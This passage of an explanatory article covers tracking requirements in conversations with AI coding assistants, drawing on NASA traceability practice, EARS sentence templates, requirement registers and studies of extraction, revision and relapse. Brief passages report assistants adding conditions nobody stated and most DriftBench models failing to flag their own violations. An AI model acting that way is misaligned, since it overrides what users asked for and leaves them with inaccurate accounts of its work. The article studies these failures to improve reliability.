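| R3 | 95th-percentile response under 200 ms | Turn 6 | Calling programs give up after 250 ms | Request handler | Timed test |
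| R4 | Logs in JSON | Turn 9 as CSV, changed at turn 23 | The new analysis tool reads only JSON | Log writer | Test that parses every line |

An empty cell in a traceability matrix shows a requirement that nobody has built or checked. NASA also advises software engineers to trace a failed test back to its requirement, because the requirement itself may be wrong.

A matrix is only as useful as the links someone thought to include. The developer could not have learned from this one that the switch to JSON threatens the response time, because R3 and R4 refer to different parts of the code. To see the risk, the developer would have needed a link between the two requirements or a note that the request handler waits for the log writer.

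### Evidence that it pays

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Mäder and Egyed, *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). They gave 71 people real maintenance tasks on two existing programs, with trace links for half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, so the results mainly reflect how well they worked out what to change, rather than how well they could program.

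Antony, who works for a company that sells traceability tools, describes the experiment in more detail in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*. One program schedules projects and the other manages medical records. Each had four tasks, based on actual bug reports for the scheduler and on changes between versions of the specification for the records system. The links appeared in a separate window, and clicking one opened the source file and highlighted the relevant code.

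| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 889 seconds | 678 seconds |
| Correct solutions | 50% | 74% |

People with links took 24% less time. The abstract's "50% more correct solutions" is a relative increase, and the absolute difference is 24 percentage points. Working time per correct solution was about 15 minutes with links and about 30 without, calculated by dividing the time by the share of correct solutions.

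*Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance* (Mader and Egyed, 2012), an earlier report by the same researchers, gave similar results. Its 52 participants were 21% faster and produced 60% more correct solutions with traceability. It used the same design as the later report and may share participants with it, so it adds little as a replication.

These participants were working on code they hadn't written, and the links were ready when they started, so the times in the table don't include the work of making them. The experiment also tested only links to code, so it doesn't show how useful it is to record each requirement's source. A coding agent can search a whole project in seconds, so it may gain less than the human participants did from a link showing where to look.

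*The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes a follow-up study by Mäder and Rempel of medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component of a program, they measured how well the existing links supported a particular development activity and compared this with the number of defects. The completeness of the links was significantly related to the defect rate. But the study was observational, and developers who keep good records may also write better code, so it provides weaker evidence that links prevent mistakes than the experiment does.

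### Why projects neglect it anyway

People most often blame cost for holding traceability back. Ruiz and colleagues surveyed 55 software practitioners, and 80% agreed that cost was the main obstacle. But only 37% thought the costs outweighed the benefits, and 86% considered traceability important. Enthusiasm among practitioners overall is probably lower, because the researchers recruited partly through LinkedIn and Reddit, and people with no interest in the subject had little reason to answer.

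*The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021), a review of 63 studies, counts not only the effort of making the links but also that of understanding them, applying them and learning how to do so. A developer of cheap, small-scale software told Ruiz and colleagues in an interview that clients had never heard of traceability and would never pay for it.

Links also go out of date. In *ReqToCode*, Schlathölter (2026) notes that a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement while the matrix, stored in a separate tool, stays unchanged. Schlathölter proposes generating a named item in the code for each requirement and having programmers refer to it. If somebody removes the requirement, code that still refers to it first produces warnings and later fails to build. This catches references to removed requirements, but not code that refers to a requirement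 without satisfying it.

Even a legal obligation does not guarantee good links. Rempel describes an analysis of documents that medical device makers submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration, which expects such documents to include traceability information. Almost all had serious defects, including missing and redundant links.

The hardest problem may be that one person records the information and another benefits from it. An analyst who writes down where a requirement came from saves time for a maintainer who may not join the project for another three years. A product owner told Ruiz and colleagues that the people who benefit are mostly not the ones who do the work.

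Engineers may also leave good links unused. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017) interviewed engineers at a company that had put considerable effort into accurate links in both directions. Some still preferred to work out the effects of a change without consulting them, and the researchers suspect that some developers saw the links as a burden.

### How each part fits a conversation

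**Identifiers** carry over with almost no effort. "R3 fails" is shorter and harder to misread than a description of the response-time limit. Turn numbers can't serve as identifiers because one message may contain several requirements. The developer's first message, for example, contains both R1 and R2.

**Source links** suit these conversations better than they suit most engineering projects. The conversation records the user's own words, so a turn number is enough to find where the user stated a requirement. The stored transcript usually survives compaction too. But a turn number can't identify a source outside the conversation. If R2, the ban on personal data in logs, comes from a privacy law or a manager's email, turn 1 is only where the developer passed it on.

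NASA's rule about requirements without a source is especially useful here, because assistants add conditions of their own. In Kruthof's measles example, no user message contained the model's limit of 1,000 residents, so anyone who looked for its source would have found the mistake. When an assistant makes a sensible design decision itself, it can ask for agreement, as NASA's engineers do.

**Rationale** is easy to record if the user gives one, but people in a hurry often don't. Asking for a reason every time would be tiresome, and a model that has to fill an empty cell may write a plausible reason that the user never had. An assistant should probably ask only when the answer would affect the work. For example, if the developer banned outside libraries because the servers cannot download packages, copying a small library into the project might be acceptable, but it might not be if the reason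 was security.

**Forward links** from requirements to tests are worth keeping, because without them nobody will notice that R2 has no check. Links to individual pieces of code are rarely worth keeping in a short project. With five requirements, it is easier to rerun every check after each edit than to use a map of the code to work out which requirements the edit could affect. Links to code become more valuable as the project grows, when a full set of tests takes hours or somebody new takes over, which is closer to what Mäder and Egyed tested. In a plain chat, there may be no lasting product to link to, only the latest reply.

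**Baselines and change control** have no natural counterpart in these conversations. Suppose the developer remarks at turn 18 that XML output might be nice one day. In a NASA project, this would have no effect until somebody submitted a change request, but an assistant may add XML to its next version of the code. At turn 30 the developer says, just as casually, that the debug endpoint is no longer needed, and this remark does change the requirements. The assistant must judge from wording and context alone which remark was a decision.

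A conversation with one user doesn't need a board, because the user already has the authority to change anything. But an assistant can still do the board's main task, working out the consequences before the change goes ahead, in one sentence: "JSON will add processing to each request, so I'll check the 200-millisecond limit again." NASA also uses official channels to settle who may ask for a change. As a rough equivalent in a conversation, the harness marks which text comes from the user, so a comment in a file or on a web page need not count as a new requirement.

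Without a baseline, requirements can also pile up unnoticed. NASA calls this "requirements creep" and warns that it makes systems more expensive and complex than anyone intended. The problem is probably worse in a conversation, where a user can add a requirement in one sentence and nobody estimates how much work it will take. A user can create a modest baseline by confirming the list at a natural break, such as just before the assistant starts writing code.

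**Verification** carries over for requirements that somebody can check. All four surviving requirements in the logging service can be checked, although R2 needs human judgement as well as a program. "Keep the code simple" can't be checked until the user says what would count as too complicated, for example a function of more than forty lines. Requirements about the assistant's conduct, such as showing a draft before sending an email, can be checked against the record of its actions.

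NASA recommends that someone independent evaluate the links where possible. This matters even more with a language model, because most of the models in DriftBench failed to flag their own violations. The verification column should therefore contain the result of a check by a program or a person, never just the assistant's claim that it complied.

### Whether the overhead defeats the purpose

People use an assistant because they can say what they want and get it at once, but a matrix with six columns and five requirements has thirty cells, and each change means revisiting some of them. In Mäder and Egyed's experiment, links saved about three and a half minutes per task. A user who spent ten minutes making them would recover the time after three such tasks, and many conversations end before then, although better solutions might justify the effort sooner. If professional engineers ignore accurate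 links that their employer has already paid for, a person who wants a working script quickly is unlikely to use them either.

The model could do the clerical work by picking out the requirements, numbering them, noting the turns and updating the list after each change. The user would only have to read the result. This would remove most of the work, and the person who benefits would no longer depend on somebody else's diligence. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, expect engineers to spend more of their effort on stating and checking requirements as code becomes easier to write, but they also say that trusted links remain a difficulty. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, had models from 2024 propose links between project documents, and envisage human analysts reviewing the proposals.

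The reply holds only if the model identifies the requirements. The component mentioned earlier caught about 89% of lasting instructions. If its misses were independent, it would have roughly a 56% chance (0.89⁵) of catching all five requirements in the logging service. A current frontier model may do considerably better, but a missed requirement is hard for the user to spot because it isn't on the list.

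The user also has to read the list, so it must be short enough that reading it takes less effort than fixing the mistakes it prevents. Five lines after a change are manageable, but users would soon stop reading forty lines after every reply. The model's errors in the list would then go unnoticed and seem authoritative because they were written down.

A list with those errors can do more harm than no list, as Zhu and Yuan found when they gave models an outdated one. A model that maintains the list must therefore update it in the same turn as the change, before writing anything else.

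Tracking requirements becomes worthwhile when a requirement must still hold after many later edits, or when breaking it would have serious consequences. It isn't worth the trouble for a single question or a ten-line script. A developer who isn't sure whether the model can track requirements reliably can write them down privately for the first ten turns, then ask the model for its list and compare the two.

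## Recording requirements as the conversation goes

A requirements register is a list, kept outside the conversation, that gives each requirement an identifier, a source turn, a status and a check. It is best built message by message, while the user still remembers what they meant. Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, asked GPT-4o to list the goals people expressed in interviews and quote the evidence. When the model read a whole transcript at once, about 16% of its quotations did not appear in the transcript. When it read four speaker turns at a time, the figure fell to 6%.

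### From a message to an entry

Suppose the developer of the logging service opens with this message: "I need a logging service for our clinic's booking system. Standard library only, and keep personal data out of the logs. At the moment someone goes through the records by hand every Friday. Start with the record format." The assistant or the developer can turn it into register entries in six steps:

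1. Pick out every passage that might limit the work.
2. Decide whether each one is a standing requirement, a task for now or background.
3. Split any passage that contains more than one requirement.
4. Rewrite each requirement so that somebody could check it.
5. Record the user's own words, the turn, the scope and the status.
6. Show the new entries to the user and ask for corrections.

"Start with the record format" is a task. The remark about Fridays is background. It may mean that the developer would like automatic reports, but they haven't asked for any. The second sentence contains two standing requirements, which need separate entries because the developer may later withdraw one and keep the other. Details that define a single limit, such as the 95% and the 200 milliseconds in R3, should stay together.

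For the fourth step, *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) suggests that a requirement should be almost as easy to verify as a true-or-false condition in a program. It should also rule something out. For example, "The code shall be good" is a poor requirement because it is hard to verify and rules nothing out.

The rewritten sentence is an interpretation, so the entry should also include the user's words. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* gives the example of a traveller who tells an assistant "Not before 6 p.m." If the assistant records this as "departs before 6 p.m.", every flight it proposes will be wrong, and the mistake will be hard to find without the original words. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had a model extract constraints from real coding sessions. Their prompt required a quotation for each constraint and excluded anything that only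 the agent had said.

A requirement's scope covers where it applies and how long it lasts. Users often don't specify the scope, so the assistant has to assume one and should state its assumption. A confirmation can be as short as "Added R1, standard library only, and R2, no personal data in the logs. I've assumed R1 covers the tests too."

### Sentence templates for requirements

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is a small set of sentence templates. Engineers at Rolls-Royce developed it while turning an airworthiness regulation into requirements for engine control systems, and published it in 2009. In *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues give one general pattern: any preconditions, then any trigger, then "the [system] shall [response]". The clauses follow the order of events, since a trigger has no effect unless the preconditions already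 hold. EARS has five types of requirement, shown here with shortened versions of the paper's engine examples.

| Type | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | None | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed. |
| Event-driven | When | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on. |
| State-driven | While | While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a minimum. |
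| Unwanted behaviour | If, then | If the airspeed reading is faulty, then the control system shall use modelled airspeed. |
| Optional feature | Where | Where the control system includes overspeed protection, it shall test that protection before dispatch. |

Writers can combine the keywords to express more complicated conditions. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a literature review, lists six types, probably because it includes combinations as a separate type.

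The developer's "95th percentile under 200 ms" becomes an event-driven requirement: "When a program sends a request, the logging service shall respond in under 200 milliseconds in at least 95% of cases." Writing out the trigger shows that the developer hasn't said how many requests will arrive at once.

"Keep personal data out of the logs" becomes "The logging service shall not write personal data to the logs." The template for unwanted behaviour would also fit, but "If a record contains personal data, then the logging service shall delete that data before writing the record" adds a design decision. The developer might prefer to reject the whole record or replace the patient's name with a code, so the first version is better until they choose.

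EARS improves the structure of a sentence but does not make vague words precise. In one rewritten requirement, the engine control system "shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations", but Mavin and colleagues do not define "unacceptable". Their case study covered only one section of one regulation. They counted eight kinds of problem before and after rewriting it, and five disappeared.

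Under this method, a requirement is also faulty if it says how to build the system. By that standard R1 is badly written, because it restricts the code instead of describing what the service does. A register for a conversation still needs such entries, as well as rules about the assistant's conduct. Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. EARS can express these rules if "the assistant" replaces "the system", as in "When the assistant has drafted an email, the assistant shall show it to the user before sending it."

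### "Keep it fast"

Suppose the developer says "keep it fast" at turn 3 and gives the 200-millisecond limit only at turn 6. For three turns, the assistant has a real requirement that nobody can check. If it leaves the requirement out of the register, it may choose a slow design. If it makes up a limit of 500 milliseconds, the register will contain a number the developer never gave, and that number will look as settled as the other entries.

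Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) begin with almost the same problem in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*. They point out that a colleague asked for a "fast" query would probably ask how fast, under what workload and how to check it, whereas a coding agent may fill the gap with its own assumptions. They studied the specification files of 114 open-source projects and derived 40 practices from the best ones. These include marking undecided points "[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]" and giving each settled requirement both a limit and the conditions under which it applies, such as results within 5 seconds for networks of up to 500 devices.

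The entry for turn 3 could therefore read "The service shall respond quickly [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: time limit and load]", with the status "open". The assistant asks once, then continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. At turn 6 it puts the number into the same entry and keeps both quotations. If the developer never gives a number, the assistant can propose one, but the entry stays open until the developer agrees.

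It is harder to show that precise specifications lead to better software. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits (recorded changes to the code) in the best-specified third of projects, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. But the better-specified projects also had more contributors (a median of 12.5, compared with 3), so the difference may have more to do with the teams than with their specifications.

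### The register at turn 12

The register might look like this after the developer has asked for a debug endpoint at turn 12, assuming they tried a first version at turn 8 and the CSV output at turn 10.

| ID | Requirement | User's words | Scope | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The service shall import only standard-library modules. | "Standard library only" (turn 1) | All code, including tests | List the imports | In force, accepted at turn 8 |
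| R2 | The service shall not write personal data to the logs. | "Keep personal data out of the logs" (turn 1) | All log output | Search for names and email addresses, then read a sample | In force, not yet checked |
| R3 | When a program sends a request, the service shall respond in under 200 ms in at least 95% of cases. | "Keep it fast" (turn 3), "95th percentile under 200 ms" (turn 6) | All requests, load still to be agreed | Timed test | In force, accepted at turn 8 |
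| R4 | The service shall write log records as CSV. | "Output as CSV" (turn 9) | Log files | Parse every line | In force, accepted at turn 10 |
| R5 | While the service is in development, it shall provide a debug endpoint. | "Add a debug endpoint for now" (turn 12) | Until the developer withdraws it | Send a request to the endpoint | In force, not yet built |

R2 stays unchecked even if the developer said "looks good" at turn 8, because nobody had read the logs. A general approval should count only for requirements that the user or a program has checked.

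Some templates have more fields. Volere, for example, includes the rationale and the acceptance criteria for each requirement. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng et al., 2025) compares Volere with EARS.

### When a requirement enters the register

Each of the five entries above was added when the developer stated the requirement. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) proposes recording a requirement only after the user has confirmed that an output satisfies it. The proposal comes from a study of 18 public accounts in which people described trying to fix unsatisfactory AI output. Thirteen were about generating code or interfaces.

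Eight of the 13 had at least one of four kinds of setback: a corrected fault came back, a repair broke something else, the tool changed things outside the request, or the user gave up and started again. In one account, the user told the tool to store money as whole numbers. The tool did so, but dropped the rule when it regenerated the code. The user understood very little of the code but noticed because fractional amounts appeared.

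Sato also found that tools acted on a correction immediately when it stated a condition somebody could check. In one account, a wireframe (a sketch of a screen layout) worked after six written prompts had failed. In another, a picture of a game board did not help. Only the wireframe showed what a correct result had to look like. This supports rewriting requirements in checkable form, although Sato already knew the outcomes when classifying the corrections.

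Sato calls the proposed record an "accepted-constraint ledger" and sets four conditions for it:

- a requirement enters the ledger when the user confirms that an output satisfies it;
- each entry includes the check that established this, or a note that it is unverified;
- if a later output breaks the requirement, the system reports this as behaviour the user can observe, not in terms of code;
- the user can retire entries, and each entry shows the turn that established it.

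Sato then checked the documentation of 12 existing mechanisms and found none described as meeting all four conditions. Ten were features of commercial tools, such as Claude Code's project file, Cursor's rules and the memories that some tools write automatically. All ten partly met the first and last conditions but did not meet the other two. The other two mechanisms were research prototypes that attach checks to rules, but they take the rules from a file the user has written and report violations in terms of code. The ten commercial features represent only three basic designs. Sato did not run any of the tools, so some may do more than their documentation describes.

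A small experiment tested whether the losses happen because models drop requirements when they rewrite code. In 20 chats, split evenly between Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5, the model wrote a short shopping-cart program. The user then told it to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents, asked for an unrelated feature, and then asked for the full code. The model kept the requirement in all 15 chats that Sato could judge. In ten more chats, the user also asked the model to restructure the program, and the model kept the requirement in all eight that Sato could judge.

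Rewriting alone therefore did not cause a loss, but the conditions were easy. The program fitted in one short file, the requirement had its own message, and the final check came two turns later. Fifteen successes are also compatible with a true loss rate of up to 18%. The accounts can't show how common losses are either, because two of the first 11 described setbacks, compared with six of the seven that Sato added later. Nobody has built or tested the ledger.

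Recording requirements only after acceptance would leave R2 out of the register even at turn 12, although the assistant has been writing code that could violate it since the first version. Sato's rule is better suited to warning the user when something that worked has stopped working. A register can serve both purposes by including a requirement as soon as the user states it and adding the turn of acceptance later, as in the status column above.

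### How accurately models extract requirements

Wang and colleagues ran the most relevant test, using long conversations with AI systems. Their extractor reads only the user's messages and stores standing rules separately from the conversation summary. It kept over 90% of the rules inserted by the researchers into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, while ordinary compaction kept 17% on average. By default, the inserted rules began with "For the rest of this session", which made them easier to recognise than most real ones. The score also penalises only missed rules, so an extractor that recorded every sentence would get 100%.

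In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 extract requirements from the transcripts of 12 hour-long interviews at a cybersecurity company. They tried four settings for how much the model's output varies. At the best setting, the model found every explicit requirement, but 27% of its entries were not requirements, which works out to about 16 real requirements and six false ones. At the most variable setting, 59% of the entries were false. The researchers chose the best setting after seeing the results, so the model would probably do worse on a new set of interviews.

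In the study by Sharfuddin and Breaux, GPT-4o found 173 of the 249 goals that the human interviewers had listed (69%), plus 30 that they had missed. The paper reports 62%, which appears to be 173 as a share of the 279 goals found by either the model or the interviewers. The interviewers also made mistakes, such as listing a goal of searching for songs by title when the speaker had described searching by mood or keyword.

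Models do not necessarily find requirements more easily in written specifications than in interviews. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports that a model missed 28 of 71 requirements in informal specifications. The model's ability also matters, since a small untrained one kept a very poor record in the tests by Varshney and Yadav. These studies used different material and mostly older models, so they do not show how often a current frontier model would make errors in a design conversation.

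### Typical mistakes

Omissions can be inconsistent. In the study of specifications, the model missed limits on battery charge and human fatigue in one scenario but caught them in the two others. Sharfuddin and Breaux ran each extraction ten times because a goal missing from one run often appeared in another. A safeguard that takes less computation would be to show users which of their messages produced no entry. They could skim those messages much faster than they could reread the conversation.

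*Inventions* may have no source, or they may exaggerate a real one. *MemGuard* (2026), a study of AI memory systems, gives the example of a system that recorded an anxiety disorder from a much weaker remark. A program can check that a quotation appears in the cited turn, but not that the quotation supports the entry. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) uses a language model to check for support. If an entry fails, its system splits the entry into separate facts to keep the true ones.

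Comparing the findings of several models also helps. In *ReqFusion* (2026), 34% of the requirements that only one model found were false, compared with 8% of those that at least two found. Most of the single-model findings were real, so the system sends them to a person for review instead of deleting them.

*Wrong scope*, such as recording a rule for all output when the developer meant it for one file, is harder to detect because the developer did say the quoted words. Only the developer can confirm which scope was intended.

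Models also *treat remarks as requirements*. In the interviews Sivakumar and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of the false entries came from people describing manual work, despite an instruction in the prompt not to infer requirements from such descriptions. The rest came from mentions of existing automation and from questions ending in "right?". GPT-4o turned praise for a playlist feature into a goal. The logging developer's remark about Fridays could easily produce a false entry for automatic reports. If a remark might be a request, the assistant can list it as a suggestion and ask about it.

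### Who should own the register

The user should decide what goes into the register, because only the user can say what they want. The model can draft the entries and the harness can store them, but the model should propose each addition or change rather than make it unasked. On a team, one named person should approve the entries. Otherwise, two colleagues may give the assistant conflicting requirements without noticing.

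According to *Requirements-First Workflow*, the coding tool Kiro drafts a requirements file in EARS form and the user reviews it for completeness. Kiro also has a Quick Spec option, in which the user answers questions at the start and the tool then continues to a task list without stopping for approval. The company recommends this option for features the user understands well. It saves time, but a misread requirement can pass into the design and the tasks before anyone sees it.

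An unreviewed register is especially misleading when tests are based on it, because code that satisfies a wrong entry will pass. Suppose the assistant records R3 as an *average* response time under 200 milliseconds. If nine requests in ten take 50 milliseconds and the tenth takes one second, the average is 145 milliseconds and the test passes, although the service is far from meeting the developer's limit. The developer could spot the error in seconds by comparing the entry with their own words from turn 6.

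## Changing and withdrawing requirements

Even a correct register goes out of date when the user changes their mind. If the user adds a requirement, the assistant can keep every entry and append a new one. If the user replaces or withdraws a requirement, the assistant has to find the old entry, stop following it and leave the others unchanged.

Wu and colleagues point out that neither "remember everything" nor "follow the latest turn" is a good enough rule for reading such a conversation. The table applies both rules to the logging service.

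| Turn | Developer's message | Remember everything | Follow the latest message | Correct active set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Add a debug endpoint for now | R1, R2, R3, CSV, endpoint | Endpoint | R1, R2, R3, CSV, endpoint |
| 23 | Change the output to JSON | R1, R2, R3, CSV, JSON, endpoint | JSON | R1, R2, R3, JSON, endpoint |
| 30 | The debug endpoint is no longer needed | R1, R2, R3, CSV, JSON, endpoint | Nothing to build | R1, R2, R3, JSON |

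An assistant that remembers every requirement can seem reliable for more than half the conversation, because this approach works until turn 23. A better rule would let a newer version replace an older one. That handles R4, where CSV and JSON are two answers to the same question, but not R5, where the developer offers nothing in place of the debug endpoint. The assistant has to recognise that the message at turn 30 cancels a request from eighteen turns earlier.

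An old requirement also leaves behind the decisions made to meet it. CSV has no natural way to store a list inside a record, so the assistant may have spread each list over several columns. If the user then switches to JSON, which can store lists directly, the extra columns will probably remain because nothing in them mentions CSV. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn that such decisions can keep influencing a model after the requirement behind them has gone.

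### Separating the effect of changes from the effect of length

The IntentFlux benchmark turns tasks that a program or a model can grade into dialogues where the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The tasks include Python functions, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. Eight models attempted 125 tasks, presented both as single messages and as dialogues with three levels of discarded material.

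Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.2% of the tasks fully right from a single message and 18.4% after the hardest dialogues. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 22.4%, and the other six models fell by 34 to 45 percentage points.

The length of the conversation explains little of this drop. In a control, the user gave the final task in the first message and then spent the same number of turns confirming that nothing had changed. The average score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 0.734 in this control, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the dialogues with changes. But the dialogues with changes also spread the task over many messages, so part of the gap could be the loss that Laban and colleagues found when they split up a request.

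*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect more cleanly by giving one item a series of new values and asking for the current one. Qwen 2.5 7B was almost always right on text of the same length in which the value never changed. When the value changed repeatedly, it failed 333 times, and in 331 of those failures it gave an earlier value of the correct item.

The model had not lost the current value. In a related test with dialogues about preferences, a classifier reading the model's internal activity could usually identify the current value even when the model answered with an old one. The fault lay in selection. While writing, a model gives each earlier passage some share of its attention, and several old values can together attract more than the current one. In a simplified case where the current value and *k* old ones match the question equally well, the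 model picks the current one with probability

1 / (*k* + 1).

Each revision adds another value the model could pick, so after four changes the chance of picking the current one would be one in five. Real models do much better than this because the values don't match equally well, but the formula shows why a fifth change can cause errors even if the first did not.

Larger models can handle more changes, but they still make mistakes when there are very many. When asked about logs with 2,048 linked operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. Design conversations don't contain that many changes. On 96 buying and scheduling problems with revised constraints, four reasoning models made the best choice 88 to 95 times. A strong model can probably handle a few clear changes, but giving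 it the final state is safer than making it reconstruct that state.

### Different routes to the same requirements

SpecPath, by Wu and colleagues, tests whether an agent's work depends on how the user arrived at the final requirements. Its five tasks come from real changes to open-source Python projects. In one, a program looks up stored secrets. If a required secret is missing, the program must raise an error, but if an optional one is missing it must return a default value. Each task has five main histories, all ending in the same requirements:

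- the *direct* history states the final requirements once;
- the *duplicate* history repeats them;
- the *split* history spreads them over several messages;
- the *override* history starts with an old version and then replaces it;
- the *cancellation* history includes a temporary requirement and then withdraws it.

The agent read the complete history before starting, and every run began with the same untouched code. The experiment therefore tests how well an agent interprets changes, without also requiring it to remove its own outdated work. Fourteen agent configurations (seven models, each in two harnesses) attempted each history three times.

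Wu and colleagues grouped the runs into blocks, each containing one run of each history by the same configuration on the same task. The last column of the table covers the 100 complete blocks in which the direct run succeeded.

| History | Average success | Failures in the 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.8% | 0 |
| Duplicate | 75.8% | 19 |
| Split | 77.7% | 11 |
| Override | 81.1% | 8 |
| Cancellation | 80.3% | 13 |

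The four indirect histories averaged 78.7%, almost the same as the direct one. Yet 35 of the 100 blocks contained at least one failure on an indirect history. The averages don't show this because gains and losses cancel out. If ten agents succeed only with the direct history and ten others succeed only with the override, the two averages are equal even though the history affected all twenty.

Chance could produce much the same result, however. Suppose an agent can do the task but fails one run in ten at random. The probability that it fails at least one of four further runs is

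1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, or about 34%.

That is very close to 35 in 100. The paper doesn't report how often an agent that succeeded with the direct history would fail if it tried it again, so readers can't tell how much of the 35% comes from the histories. The duplicate history caused the most failures although it changed nothing, which also suggests that replacement and withdrawal were not the main cause.

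Other limits make the figure imprecise. Only 127 of the 210 planned blocks were complete, and most of the gaps came from service failures and missing run data. The share of blocks with a failure ranged from 16% on one task to 47% on another, and five tasks can't represent software work in general. SpecPath shows that one success with a tidy specification is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again, but it doesn't show that a single clear replacement or cancellation lowers agents' average accuracy. IntentFlux found large losses in accuracy, but its dialogues contained many more changes.

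### Relapse after a withdrawal

Zhu measured relapse directly, using a system called ReBIND. In each test, a user asks for a Python function and two, five or eight empty helper functions with different names. After an unrelated request, the user tells the model not to define the second helper any more. A program checks whether the final code still defines it.

With two helpers, the small model Qwen3-8B relapsed in 1.1% of runs. The rate rose to 23.8% with five helpers and 40.3% with eight. Leaving out the unrelated request lowered the rates to 0.7%, 10.5% and 30.4%. Adding turns after the withdrawal made no clear difference, so the model seems to have misapplied the withdrawal from the start rather than forgotten it later.

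Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 runs each, so their true relapse rate in this test is below roughly 0.5%.

The test is artificial in ways that could push the rates in either direction. The requests for helpers were almost identical, and all but one stayed in force, so the small model may have been completing a pattern. Real requirements vary more. But the scripts contained no earlier assistant replies, so the withdrawn helper had never appeared in any code. In a real session, it would already be in the file and the assistant would have to delete it. The near-zero rates for stronger models don't show whether they would do that reliably.

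Tests that check only the active requirements can miss a relapse into following an old one. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) sent an addition, a correction or a withdrawal while the agents were working on websites. For comparison, they withheld the message in some runs and still graded the agent against the final request. These runs almost always failed when the missing message was a correction, but passed much more often when it was a withdrawal, because following an unnecessary condition can still lead to an acceptable answer.

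### Compiling the active set

ReBIND keeps a register with a checker for each requirement. When the user withdraws a requirement, its entry becomes a *withdrawal record*. The text and the checker remain, but the requirement no longer binds. ReBIND then *compiles the active set*, which means writing all the requirements in force as one clean specification. The model receives this specification instead of the conversation, so the withdrawn requirement appears nowhere in its input. After turn 30, the specification for the logging service could read:

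> Task: update the logging service in the attached files.
> 1. Import only standard-library modules, including in tests.
> 2. Do not write personal data to the logs.
> 3. Answer at least 95% of requests in under 200 milliseconds.
> 4. Write log records as JSON.

Zhu compared three ways of handling relapse, each in 402 runs with Qwen3-8B. All three used the same checkers for active requirements and the same limits of three attempts and 4,000 tokens.

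| Method | Relapse |
|---|---|
| Check the code without knowing which requirements the user has withdrawn, and retry after a failure | 25.0% |
| Check for withdrawn requirements too, report any relapse to the model, and retry | 2.5% |
| Compile the active set before the model starts | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came simply from checking for relapse. After withdrawing a requirement, users can do the same without special software by checking whether the old behaviour has returned and, if so, asking the assistant to remove it.

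Compilation used 1.49 times as many tokens per delivered task as the plain conversation. In a separate test with one attempt per task, the program could not read the code in 6.0% of replies with compilation, compared with 0.2% for the plain conversation, and the average score was 3.4 points lower with compilation. The relapse rate excludes these unreadable replies, but compilation would still have had less relapse than the plain conversation if all of them had been relapses.

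Adding a clean list of requirements while leaving the old conversation in place may not work as well. Zhang and colleagues tried this in IntentFlux, using a tracker that listed the active requirements before the model answered. The average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, which closed less than half of the gap to the single-message score of 0.778.

Starting from nothing may discard information that is in the work so far but not in the specification. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of handling a changed request, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on web tasks such as finding a flight. It scored each method by the average share of constraints that the agent met.

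| What happened after each change | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carried on with the original messages | 0.647 | 807,000 |
| It received all the instructions rewritten as one, and kept its history and open pages | 0.718 | 659,000 |
| It received the rewritten instruction and kept only its open pages | 0.663 | 673,000 |
| It received the rewritten instruction and started again | 0.525 | 844,000 |

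Agents had at most 100 steps, which penalised those that had to repeat work. Even so, the result suggests that it is better to rewrite the requirements and keep the existing work. Web agents also benefited from keeping their history, perhaps because it recorded what they had already found. A coding agent has most of that information in its files, so starting a new conversation with a compiled specification and the current code should lose less information, though nobody has compared these options for code.

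### Training a model to track its own requirements

Compilation needs a program or a person to maintain the register. Varshney and Yadav asked whether a model could do it alone. Their training method, StateWise, is for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Llama 3.1 8B was first told, without any extra training, to list the active and withdrawn requirements before each reply. Every measure got worse. The share of active requirements met fell, as described earlier, relapse rose from 10.9% to 16.2%, and the share of conversations with no fault at any turn fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. Only 0.3% of the model's lists were exactly right, and its list of withdrawn requirements was always empty.

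Training on correct examples fixed most of the lists but also made the model relapse more often. On a test that included unfamiliar kinds of requirement, its relapse rate was 24.6%, compared with 13.0% for the original model. Training on ordinary single-turn instructions also raised the rate, to 16.4%. Practice at following requirements seems to have made the model follow withdrawn ones more often.

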